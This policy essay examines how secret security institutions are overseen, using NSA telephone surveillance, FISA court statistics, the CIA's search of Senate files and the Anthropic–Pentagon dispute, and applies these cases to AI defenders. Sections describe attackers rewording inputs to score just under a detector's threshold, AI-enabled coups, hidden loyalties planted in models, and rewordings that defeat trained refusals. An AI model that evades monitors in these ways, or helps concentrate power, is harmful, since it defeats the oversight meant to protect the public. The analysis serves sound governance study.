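For misuse to have consequences, an outsider has to learn what the guardian did, recognise that a rule forbids it, and get someone with power to act on the complaint. Secrecy can make each step less likely to succeed by hiding the facts, hiding the law, and leaving victims unable to prove that the guardian affected them. If it cuts each step's chance of success from one in two to one in ten, the share of misuse that has consequences falls from one case in eight to one in a thousand.

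The condition only describes people who know they are doing wrong, which leaves out much mission creep. Detection still matters in those cases, because someone has to notice a mistake before anyone can correct it.

### A secret meaning for "relevant"

The NSA's bulk collection of American telephone records involved all three kinds of secrecy. By 2006, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI ask the surveillance court for business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. That May the court used the section to let the NSA collect nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies every day, though most readers of the law would picture an agent asking for a suspect's hotel bills. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The NSA had been collecting such records since late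 2001 on the President's authority alone.

The government argued that all the records were relevant because the NSA might one day find something relevant among them. By the same argument, the FBI could demand everyone's bank records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent agency that reviews American counterterrorism programmes, called this definition of relevance circular and unlimited in scope. It also pointed out that the records had no connection to any specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them, and that Section 215 did not authorise the NSA to collect anything.

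This was secret law, a binding legal interpretation that the public, and often most legislators, cannot read. The surveillance court did not write an opinion explaining its reasoning until August 2013, more than seven years after it first approved the programme. Meanwhile, Congress twice extended Section 215 without changing it. In 2011 the government prepared a classified summary of the programme for members of Congress, but the House Intelligence Committee did not pass it on to the rest of the House. The board rejected the idea that Congress had approved the secret interpretation by renewing the statute.

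Officials had a reason for secrecy, since terrorists who knew about the programme might have stopped using telephones. But the government could have explained its legal theory without naming any target or company. In *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the board's chairman testified that the government should have announced in 2006 that it intended to use Section 215 for bulk collection. More generally, he said that no lasting programme affecting Americans' rights should rest on an interpretation that a person would not naturally find in the statute. This seems right, and such openness would have done the NSA little harm, because a careful terrorist would already have assumed that somebody could obtain telephone records.

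### The alert list

The main safeguard in the court's approval was that an NSA analyst could search the records only by starting from a number that one of 22 officials had linked to terrorism on "reasonable, articulable suspicion". The search could then return that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one starting number would bring in about a million others, so the limit on starting numbers mattered a great deal.

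In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had been breaking this rule. The agency's software compared each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its analysts, and notified the analysts of any match. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) records that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list, about 11%, had met the required standard.

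In its first report to the court, in August 2006, the NSA described a list of 3,980 numbers and falsely stated that every foreign number on it had passed the test. It repeated this description in later reports. The agency lawyer who drafted the first report had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected the error.

The Department of Justice conceded in its *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) that these descriptions were inaccurate. It explained that some staff had thought the rule applied only to records the NSA had already "archived". Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity", since such a reading would have let the NSA escape the rule by choosing where to store the data. The agency's director also admitted that no single person had fully understood how the system worked. In a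 separate incident in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the records with 2,373 foreign numbers.

Walton concluded that the safeguards had been broken so often that they had "never functioned effectively". For the next six months, the NSA needed the court's approval for each number it searched. Walton let the collection continue because the government insisted it was vital. In September 2009, he restored the old arrangement with more detailed rules.

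The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board saw no evidence of bad faith here, and the government reported its own violations, so the deterrence condition explains little of what went wrong. Oversight failed mainly because the court knew only what the NSA told it, and for more than two years the NSA's account was false.

### The leak and the lawsuit

A few legislators knew about the programme but could not discuss it. Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* recounts how Senator Ron Wyden of the Intelligence Committee warned in 2011 that the government had secretly reinterpreted the law, though he was not free to say how. At a public hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly."

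Wyden's staff had sent Clapper's office the question a day earlier. They later asked the office to correct his answer, but it did not do so publicly, and the senators who knew the answer was wrong were not allowed to say so. That June, once the programme was public, Clapper apologised for a "clearly erroneous" answer and said he had been thinking of a different programme. Prosecutors never charged him.

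On 5 June 2013, The Guardian published a secret court order that Edward Snowden had leaked. It required a Verizon company to hand over records of all its customers' calls. Six days later the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), one of those customers, sued.

Without the leak, the ACLU probably could not have shown the concrete injury that American courts require before they will hear a case. In February 2013, the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because Amnesty International and the other plaintiffs could not show that the government was intercepting their messages. It called their argument a "speculative chain of possibilities". The judges in *ACLU v. Clapper* did not consider the ACLU's claim speculative, because the government's own order covered the group's records. ZwillGen's *Second Circuit Finds Bulk Telephony Metadata Collection Program Exceeds Patriot Act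 Authority* quotes the court's view that Congress had probably assumed the targets of such orders "would rarely even know" about them.

A trial judge dismissed the case in December 2013, stressing the programme's importance in preventing terrorism, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*. On 7 May 2015 three appeal judges unanimously reversed that decision, calling the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". Steptoe's *Second Circuit Declares NSA's Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful* shows that they objected to its covering data that might become useful only at some unknown future time. They ruled on the statute and left the constitutional questions open. They also declined to halt the programme, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks and Congress was already debating it.

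Secrecy had also protected the claim that the programme worked. In 2009 the government cited 275 reports to the FBI and three preliminary investigations that resulted, which did not much impress Walton. Five years later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified files, could not find "a single instance" in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

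The programme gave investigators extra leads on known suspects, and it could save time in an emergency by reassuring them that a foreign plot had no American side. Two of the board's five members opposed ending it. Still, its benefits were modest for a programme that officials had described under oath as vital.

Congress ended bulk collection under Section 215 with the USA FREEDOM Act in June 2015, and the NSA stopped that November. Under the new law, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA needed a court order to obtain specific ones. The agency gave up this narrower programme in 2019. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the Justice Department and the intelligence committees had all supervised the original programme for years, but no judge heard both sides argue its legal basis until a leak made the programme public.

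### Secret law after 2015

The 2015 law also required the government to review the surveillance court's important opinions for release, but it has not ended secret law. In March 2026, Wyden told the Senate that the government relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that directly affected Americans' privacy, and that several administrations had refused to declassify it (Wyden, 2026, *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*). The next month, he reported that the Director of National Intelligence had also refused (Congressional Record, 2026). The public also cannot read the surveillance court's March 2026 opinion on Section 702, which the privacy group EPIC sued for in November.

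Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports that Wyden left a classified letter about the interpretation with the House's security office. Members of Congress could read the letter before voting, but their constituents could not. Nobody without a clearance can judge how serious the matter is, though Wyden's 2011 warning turned out to be accurate.

### The CIA and the Senate's computers

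Even overseers with security clearances are vulnerable if the agency they are investigating controls their files. Starting in 2009, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA would not send its records to the Senate and made the investigators work in a building it had leased in Virginia, on computers it supplied. It agreed to stay out of the part of the network where they kept their work.

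In January 2014 CIA staff searched that part of the network anyway, to find out how the investigators had obtained an internal CIA review that supported some of their criticisms. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, made the dispute public in March. Langston (2015) recounts in *Rediscovering Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that Feinstein called the search a potential effort to intimidate Congress and asked whether the committee's work "can be thwarted by those we oversee". She also said that the CIA had removed about 900 documents from the investigators' computers in 2010.

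The CIA's director, John Brennan, at first dismissed the accusation. In July the agency's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologised. The inspector general also found that the CIA's request for the Justice Department to consider a criminal case against the Senate staff was based on inaccurate information.

The CIA was entitled to worry about a possible leak of classified material, but it could have taken its concern to the committee before it searched. Senator John McCain said the search was in some ways "worse than criminal". The Justice Department brought no charges, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no punishment. In terms of the deterrence condition, detection succeeded but the penalty F was close to zero, and more openness could not have made up for that.

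### What an AI defender needs to hide

Operators of AI defenders have good reasons for secrecy. An attacker who has a copy of a classifier and knows its threshold can keep rewording an attack until it scores just below that threshold. Small changes may be enough, since many of the commands flagged in Olickel's test scored only just above the threshold. Some attackers are themselves AI models, which could learn a published detection rule from their training data or look it up.

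Cryptographers have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. AI defenders cannot meet this standard, at least for now. A detector has no separate key, so they have to keep what it looks for secret.

An operator can keep its detection methods secret and still publish its rules. Drivers know the speed limit even when they do not know where the cameras are. A hospital could publish the rule that no AI agent may copy patient records without permission, but not reveal that its monitor reacts when an agent opens 200 records in a minute.

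AI makes the rules and the clues harder to separate, because the written policy a reasoning model applies often contains both. A company that keeps the whole document secret to protect the clues ends up with secret law. OpenAI's public ban on "illicit activity", for example, is about as elastic as "relevant", and users cannot tell how an internal guideline might interpret it. Operators should write the rules and the clues as separate documents from the start.

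| Information | Value to an attacker | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Current signatures, clues and exact thresholds | High | Only overseers see them |
| Known weaknesses | High until someone fixes them | Only overseers see them until the fix, then public |
| Legal authority and rules | Almost none | Public |
| Categories monitored | Low if they are broad | Public |
| Share of alerts that are false | Low | Public |
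| Share of attacks missed | Moderate, and high if broken down by method | Overall figure public, details for overseers |
| Number of interventions | Low unless the numbers are small | Public in ranges, after a delay |

*Testimony of Jake Laperruque* (2024) proposed similar rules for American security agencies that use AI. Each year, the agencies would report what types of AI they used, on what data and for what purposes, how many people it affected, and how many court cases included evidence from it. They would also have to review their legal analyses and their assessments of how well the systems worked for possible release. These rules would not bind a private company that runs its own defender, but most of them could apply to one.

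### Whether totals help attackers

Security officials sometimes object that even totals reveal something to attackers, and they can be right. Suppose a company publishes the number of attempts to steal its models that it detects each month, usually about five. A criminal group makes 40 attempts in May, and the company reports six. The group now knows that its method works. If the company had waited six months and reported "fewer than 100" for the half-year, the group would have learned almost nothing. In January 2014 the American government accepted a compromise of this kind by letting technology companies publish the number of national security orders they received in ranges of 250 or 1,000. When a defender blocks attacks openly, its totals reveal even less, because attackers can already see which attempts failed.

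The objection is stronger for missed attacks, because the deterrence condition applies to attackers too. Publishing that a defender catches 95% of attacks will deter some attackers, but publishing a rate of 30% would encourage them. The operators with the weakest defenders therefore have the best excuse for silence, even though they are the ones overseers most need to know about. Publishing a single overall figure seems a reasonable compromise. A criminal who reads that a defender misses one attack in five still has to find out which attacks it misses, and risks being caught while trying. Anyone who can make ten independent attempts at no risk has an 89% chance of getting at least one through, but would soon discover this without the figure. If a defender is so weak that publishing the overall figure would cause a rush of attacks, the operator could show the figure to overseers immediately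 and publish it after fixing the defender.

Published totals have already helped overseers of surveillance. The American government publishes the number of foreigners it targets under Section 702, which was more than 291,000 in 2024, but refuses to estimate how many Americans' messages it collects in the process. *Wyden Calls for Reforms to FISA Section 702*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, cites another published count, of "sensitive" searches, such as those for journalists and political organisations, which had more than tripled in a year. The FBI would not explain the increase. The searches may have been proper, but without the count no outsider could have asked about them.

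The accuracy of a reported total depends on the records behind it. In 2006 the NSA gave the surveillance court an exact number, but the description that came with it was wrong. An AI defender's overseers therefore need to check the operator's account by running their own test messages through the system and comparing its logs with the published figures. They should keep their notes and copies of the logs on machines that the operator cannot open, or they will be in the same position as the Senate's investigators. Even then, they may not be able to tell the public everything they find, since some AI companies can redact their outside evaluators' reports.

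## Who answers for what an AI defender does

Overseers who can see everything an AI defender did still need to know who should answer for it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule operations. One night a surgeon falls ill, and the agent moves several hundred appointments at once. The AI defender that guards the hospital's network mistakes this for an attack and asks an analyst at a security company to approve a shutdown. The analyst clicks "yes", and the hospital cancels two days of surgery and loses $600,000. One patient gets much worse while waiting.

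The hospital and the patient could seek redress from the developer that trained the model, the security company that runs the defender, the government agency that told hospitals to install one, or the analyst. Each of these four may be able to avoid liability under American law.

### Following the hospital's claim

The developer probably has no contract with the hospital. The patient could sue the developer for selling a defective product, but American courts disagree about whether software is a product. The hospital's loss is purely financial, and a negligence claim usually can't recover that kind of loss without a contract. The developer can also argue that the model worked properly and the security company set the threshold too low.

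European law is more favorable to the patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes defects easier to prove when the technology is very complex. But only individuals can claim under it, so the hospital could not use it.

The security company's duties come mainly from its contract, and such contracts often cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees. If the hospital pays $50,000 a year, it might recover a twelfth of its loss. A special immunity is less likely to protect the company than this cap. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allowed companies to monitor networks and take defensive measures with the owner's consent, but it shielded them from lawsuits only for monitoring and sharing information about threats. Congress apparently left defensive measures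 out of that protection because disabling a system could do more damage than watching it.

The EU's AI Act divides duties among the model's provider, the system's provider and the organisation that deploys the system. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that agents make this division harder to apply, because each party knows less about what the others have done. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will not start until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many AI defenders may not be covered even then, because under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

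The agency has the strongest protection from lawsuits. Americans can sue the federal government only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for employees' negligence, but it makes an exception for decisions that involve policy judgement, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". A decision to make hospitals install fast-acting defenders would very likely fall under that exception.

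The agency's involvement may also protect its supplier. In 1988 the Supreme Court heard a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. It ruled that military suppliers are not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. Courts have not settled whether this defence covers civilian security software. If it does, the security company could blame the agency's specifications, the agency could rely on its discretion, and the hospital would recover nothing from either.

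The analyst is the easiest person to blame. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, so a lawsuit would probably lead back to the security company and its contract. But the analyst could still be fired for the mistake. Someone who has 30 seconds to decide, and whose last 200 alerts were all correct, is hardly making a decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

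Lawmakers could make the security company pay for wrongful shutdowns whether or not it was negligent, and let it recover some of the money from the developer. This seems the most sensible place to start, because the company sets the threshold for a shutdown and can buy insurance. But a company that pays for every false positive and nothing for a missed attack will set the threshold too high. It would have to be partly liable for both kinds of mistake, which would raise the price for small hospitals.

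### Constitutional limits and terms of service

The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, binds the American government but not private companies. A company can read its customers' messages as far as its terms of service and ordinary statutes allow. It can often pass what it finds to the police, who might have needed a warrant to look for it themselves. In a 1984 case, Federal Express employees opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Supreme Court held that federal agents could look inside again without a warrant, because the employees had already ended the owner's privacy.

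If government officials direct a company to search on their behalf, courts can treat the company as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment. Cases where officials only encourage a company are harder to classify. The Canadian ministers who pressed OpenAI for more referrals influenced how many people it would report, but did not choose which people.

AI makes the rule about repeated searches harder to apply. Google's software once matched four email attachments to known images of child abuse, and a police officer opened them, which nobody at Google had done. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that the officer had needed a warrant because he learned more from the images than Google had. Other appeals courts have allowed similar searches. An AI monitor can do much more than match files, because it can read and summarise a whole conversation. If judges count this as a private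 search, a company's routine monitoring could let police read all its users' conversations without a warrant.

Companies need to monitor their own services, and requiring a judge's approval to read a security log would be absurd. The risk comes from combining a company's freedom to monitor with a government's power to punish. The legal contrast between companies and governments is weaker in Europe, where data-protection law binds both.

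### Immunity for the telephone companies

American telephone companies learned in 2008 that Congress might protect them from lawsuits if they had helped the government break the law. In December 2005, The New York Times revealed that the NSA had been monitoring, without warrants, the international calls and emails of people in the United States. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, gave the Electronic Frontier Foundation documents about a secret room in San Francisco where equipment copied internet traffic. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits.

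*Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008) explains that federal law already protected companies that followed its established procedures when assisting with surveillance. A careful company could therefore have insisted on the proper paperwork. Officials acknowledged that they had run this programme outside those procedures.

The FISA Amendments Act, which also created Section 702, protected the companies retroactively. The Attorney General could certify either that a company had not helped with the programme, or that it had helped between 11 September 2001 and 17 January 2007 after receiving written assurances that the President had authorised the programme and that it had been "determined to be lawful". A judge then had to dismiss the lawsuit if "substantial evidence" supported the certification, and did not have to decide whether the programme was legal.

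Supporters of immunity argued that intelligence agencies get much less information without the companies' willing help. They also had a point about fairness, since the companies had acted on the President's word after a terrible attack. Opponents replied that immunity would remove the penalties meant to deter illegal surveillance. In the Congressional Record's *FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (2008), Senator Russ Feingold complains that more than 70 senators still knew virtually nothing about the programme. Two weeks later, the Senate passed the bill by 69 votes to 28. If Feingold's count was right and nobody had briefed the others by then, at least 40 of those 69 senators voted for the bill knowing virtually nothing about the programme.

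In the Ninth Circuit's *Hepting v. AT&T Corp* (2011), the judges upheld the immunity in 33 lawsuits and noted that Congress had left claims against the government intact. Those claims failed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Jewel v. National Security Agency*, a trial judge dismissed the main one in 2010 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the surveillance affected them personally. The appeals court revived it the following year, but it ended in 2022 without a ruling on whether the surveillance was legal. Two lawyers for an Islamic charity initially did better because the government had accidentally given the charity a secret document about the surveillance. They won about $20,000 each in 2010, but an appeals court overturned the award because Congress had not waived the government's immunity from such claims.

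Immunity can be sensible when Congress sets the conditions in advance, because companies then have a reason to demand a court order. Retroactive immunity weakens that reason. It also did not help Qwest, a telephone company that reportedly refused to give the NSA customers' call records without a court order. An AI company that receives an improper request to monitor someone could reasonably conclude from this that it needs only a letter from the government.

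### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also restrict what a government does by refusing to sell its product for certain uses. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to drop those too. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without them.

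Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military.

The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She struck down one of the designations, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October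 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

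The Pentagon's case deserves serious consideration because voters do not elect Anthropic's managers, and a military that depends on a model cannot have it stop working mid-operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the court majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The majority also thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon considered authorised.

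But this reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and that Anthropic had no back door into it after delivery. That left the government's lack of trust in Anthropic, which Lin traced mainly to the company's criticism.

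The phrase "all lawful uses" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because a supplier that agrees to it also agrees to legal interpretations it may never see. The government once secretly decided, for example, that "relevant" records included those of nearly everyone's calls.

Anthropic's restrictions were a fairly weak check even before the dispute. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The government version recorded risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic could not read them. Hegseth also told the company that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. One supplier's refusal can do little more than delay a customer who can go elsewhere. Its main value may be that it makes the disagreement public, and other suppliers will be less willing to do that if they could lose billions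 of dollars in business, as Anthropic says it has.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and wrote the memorandum justifying the company's designation, now helps shape national AI policy. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Michael among the force's members, along with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the Vice President and the defence and Treasury secretaries, and describes the trade commission's chairman as joint head.

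The Super Intelligence Force is a policy task force and does not operate any AI defender. It will coordinate federal work on AI and consult companies, religious organisations and others. It is due to report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, which is normal for a group that advises a president but would be a poor way to supervise an AI defender. If the task force's report recommends that intelligence agencies run one, the officials who helped write its mandate could also be using it. Congress would then need to create a separate line of responsibility.

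### When abuses needed many people

Individuals who refused to go along have sometimes constrained guardian institutions when courts and suppliers did not. The Army's surveillance of civilians in the 1960s needed nearly 1,000 plainclothes investigators. Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, exposed it in a magazine article in January 1970. In March 2004 James Comey, then acting Attorney General, refused to certify part of the NSA's secret surveillance as legal. Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign, and President Bush changed the programme.

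Outsiders could also find the paperwork. On 8 March 1971, eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. They took more than 1,000 documents and posted copies to newspapers and members of Congress. One routing slip carried the unexplained word "COINTELPRO". Carl Stern, a television reporter, asked the government what it meant, sued when officials would not explain, and received the first files in December 1973. The FBI never caught the burglars, and most of them came forward in 2014.

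The burglary worked because FBI headquarters had to send written instructions to small-town offices, but an AI defender's instructions might never leave a well-guarded server. Digital records can also leak, as Edward Snowden showed in 2013, but someone with access still has to be willing to take the risk.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a broader version of this argument. People who seize power illegally have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and enough refusals can stop them. If AI systems can do that work, a small group that controls them no longer needs to persuade many others. The paper warns about AI built to be loyal to particular leaders, loyalties that somebody hides in a model during training, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. Misusing an AI defender needs far less cooperation than a coup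 does, so the argument is, if anything, stronger for defenders.

A simple calculation shows why numbers matter. If an abuse needs n people and each independently has a chance q of refusing publicly or leaking, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose each person independently has a 1% chance of objecting. An operation with 1,000 people is almost certain to have at least one objector. One with 52 people, the size of the CHAOS staff, has a 41% chance, and one with three people has a 3% chance.

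The formula overstates how brave people were. COINTELPRO lasted nearly 15 years before the burglars exposed it. Agencies choose people for loyalty and show each of them only part of the work, and people tend to keep quiet when none of their colleagues object. Human refusal was an unreliable check, but it sometimes worked when every other check had failed.

### Whether models can refuse instead

Developers can train models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such seizures have required, and to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic. A well-trained model could be more reliable than a frightened employee because it has no income or pension to lose, and a developer can test its refusals thousands of times before release.

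In the formula, each of 1,000 people has a separate chance to object, but 1,000 copies of one model will tend to make the same judgement, so they are not independent checks. If training has left a gap, or a user finds wording that gets around the refusal, all the copies may fail together. Using models from several developers would help somewhat, though models trained in similar ways may share the same gaps.

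Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it. This matters most for governments and large companies, which may get special versions with fewer restrictions or start from an open model. Trained refusal therefore protects the public mainly from people who can use a model but not modify it.

Even an unmodified model may not know enough to refuse. If it receives one message at a time and has to decide whether each contains confidential information, it cannot tell that the operator is looking for a journalist's source. A clerk doing the same job might learn the purpose from colleagues. Giving the model more context would make its refusals better informed, but would also give a defender more information about everyone it watches. And if a model refuses whenever something looks suspicious, attackers could easily paralyse it by making a legitimate defence look like an abuse.

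Logs make up for some of this if the operator cannot delete them. AI systems can record every instruction they receive and every action they take, whereas people can plan much of an abuse in conversation without leaving a record.

Refusing an improper order does not by itself expose it. The operator can reword the request or switch to another model, and nobody else will know. Pyle and Klein mattered because they went to outsiders, which Anthropic asks Claude not to do on its own initiative. Operators could instead send every refusal automatically to an independent overseer, together with the instruction that caused it. Many of these reports would concern misunderstandings, and the overseer would have to protect confidential material, but the overseer could see when an operator had tried several models before finding one that complied.

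## Courts, warrants and limits built into the tools

Whether an employee or supplier refuses an improper request is partly luck, so many countries also rely on judges to refuse such requests. Whether this works depends on what the judges can see, what they can forbid, and whether the agency then behaves differently. Changes in behaviour are the hardest to check, because security agencies rarely publish figures on what they do. The FBI's searches for Americans in Section 702 data are an exception, because the American government has published a count every year since 2022.

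### How the surveillance court works

The Chief Justice picks the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's 11 federal judges for terms of up to seven years. The court normally hears only the government's side. A judge who signs an ordinary search warrant also hears one side, but the suspect can challenge the warrant at trial. Most people affected by the surveillance court's orders never learn of them, and those who go on trial have almost never been able to read the government's application.

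The court does two very different jobs. One is to review requests to wiretap someone inside the United States, for which the government must show probable cause that the person is an agent of a foreign power and uses the phone or email account in question. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counts 278 individual orders of this general kind in 2025. They covered about 606 targets, 49 of them Americans.

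Under Section 702, the court approves a whole programme. Each year the government submits the categories of intelligence it wants and its rules for choosing targets and for storing and searching their messages. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) explains that the judges do not learn who the targets are. In 2025 the agencies had 349,823 targets chosen under these general rules, about 577 for every target whose case a judge examined.

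No court could examine 350,000 cases one by one. But a court that approves only the rules has to learn from the government how those rules work in practice. The government's account of how the NSA's alert list worked was wrong for more than two years.

Congress has tried to make the hearings less one-sided. Since 2015 the court has had a panel of outside lawyers it can appoint to advise it, and since 2024 it must normally appoint at least one for each yearly review of Section 702. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reports that the judges and the government have frequently accepted these lawyers' arguments. Goitein (2026) told Congress that the court still hears only from the government in too many cases. The outside lawyers also have no client who could tell them when the government has its facts wrong.

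### Whether the court is a rubber stamp

From 1979 to 2012 the government submitted more than 33,900 surveillance applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rejected 11 of them, about one in 3,000. Judge Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, said in 2013 that this figure left out applications the government had changed or withdrawn after the court objected. Over three months that summer, the court found that its questions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of cases. Later official statistics include such changes. In 2017 the court denied 26 of 1,614 applications outright, denied 50 in part and modified 391, so 29% were not approved as submitted.

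A high approval rate is poor evidence that the court is weak, because American judges reject ordinary wiretap applications just as rarely, and an agency that knows the standard will stop submitting hopeless requests. The share of applications that judges modify is more informative, although a modification can range from dropping a target to requiring an extra report.

In February 2025, the court refused to let the government use Section 702 against international drug trafficking, because the CIA's and NSA's rules did not reflect the law's stricter standard for keeping and sharing information about Americans. Without that standard, the agencies could have passed on evidence of ordinary drug crimes that had little to do with foreign intelligence. The agencies rewrote their rules in March, and the court approved them in April on condition that it received quarterly figures and random samples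 of the searches. The court improved the rules, but PCLOB considers it too early to judge their effect on privacy.

Judges reading a surveillance application can correct the legal standard it uses, but they cannot easily spot a false statement of fact. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The court had approved all four without catching them. Marquis (2025), in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization*, notes that the FBI's failure to substantiate its claims was widespread. When the inspector general sampled 29 other applications, four had no supporting file and the other 25 all contained apparent errors, though the Justice Department later judged nearly all of those errors minor.

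The court was more effective in 2016, after the NSA admitted that its analysts had been searching for Americans in a part of the Section 702 data where the rules forbade it. Instead of approving the programme for another year, the court granted only short extensions. In April 2017 the NSA stopped collecting messages that mentioned a target but were neither to nor from one, the practice that had made this data so sensitive. The government told PCLOB that it has never resumed this collection, and Congress has since banned it. The court's task was easier because the NSA could give up one kind of collection and keep the rest.

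### What reduced the FBI's searches

The court also helped make it possible to count the FBI's searches. In January 2018 Congress required agencies to record every search term that identified an American. The FBI proposed to keep records that did not separate Americans from foreigners. That October the court held that the FBI's procedures violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, as the Brennan Center's *How the FBI Violated the Privacy Rights of Tens of Thousands* (2019) recounts. The government appealed and lost on the record-keeping. In one incident the court described, the FBI had, against its lawyers' advice, searched for more than 70,000 identifiers belonging to people with access to its own buildings and systems.

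Despite the ruling, the number of searches rose from about 1.3 million in the year to November 2020 to 3.4 million in the following year. Marquis reports that in 2022 the court found about 278,000 improper searches for information about Americans. Some staff had misunderstood the rules, but the software also contributed. FBI staff often search many databases at once, and their system included Section 702 data by default, so an agent looking up a name for an unrelated case could search Americans' emails by accident.

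In the summer of 2021, the FBI changed the default so that users had to choose to include the data. It recorded 3,171,012 searches in the first half of that year and 223,041 in the second, a fall of 93%. PCLOB gives two reasons not to credit the new default with the whole fall. From June, an FBI lawyer had to approve any batch of 100 or more search terms. The first-half total also came almost entirely from a few huge batches that one user ran to find possible victims of Russian hackers.

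If those batches held the 1.9 million search terms the government had earlier reported, other searches still fell by at least 82%, from about 1.27 million to at most 223,000. If PCLOB's description is right, the figures do not show how much routine searching fell.

The FBI went on adding restrictions, and the counts went on falling until 2024.

| Year to November | Searches for Americans | Main changes during the year |
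|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.4 million searches, or about 3 million distinct terms | Data excluded by default; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; written reason before reading messages |
| 2022 | About 204,000 searches, or 119,383 distinct terms | Senior approval for searches on politicians, journalists and religious figures; yearly training |
| 2023 | 57,094 distinct terms | Penalties for careless searches; lawyers approve every batch; written reason before searching |
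| 2024 | 5,518 distinct terms | By law, a supervisor or lawyer approves every search and the Justice Department audits it |
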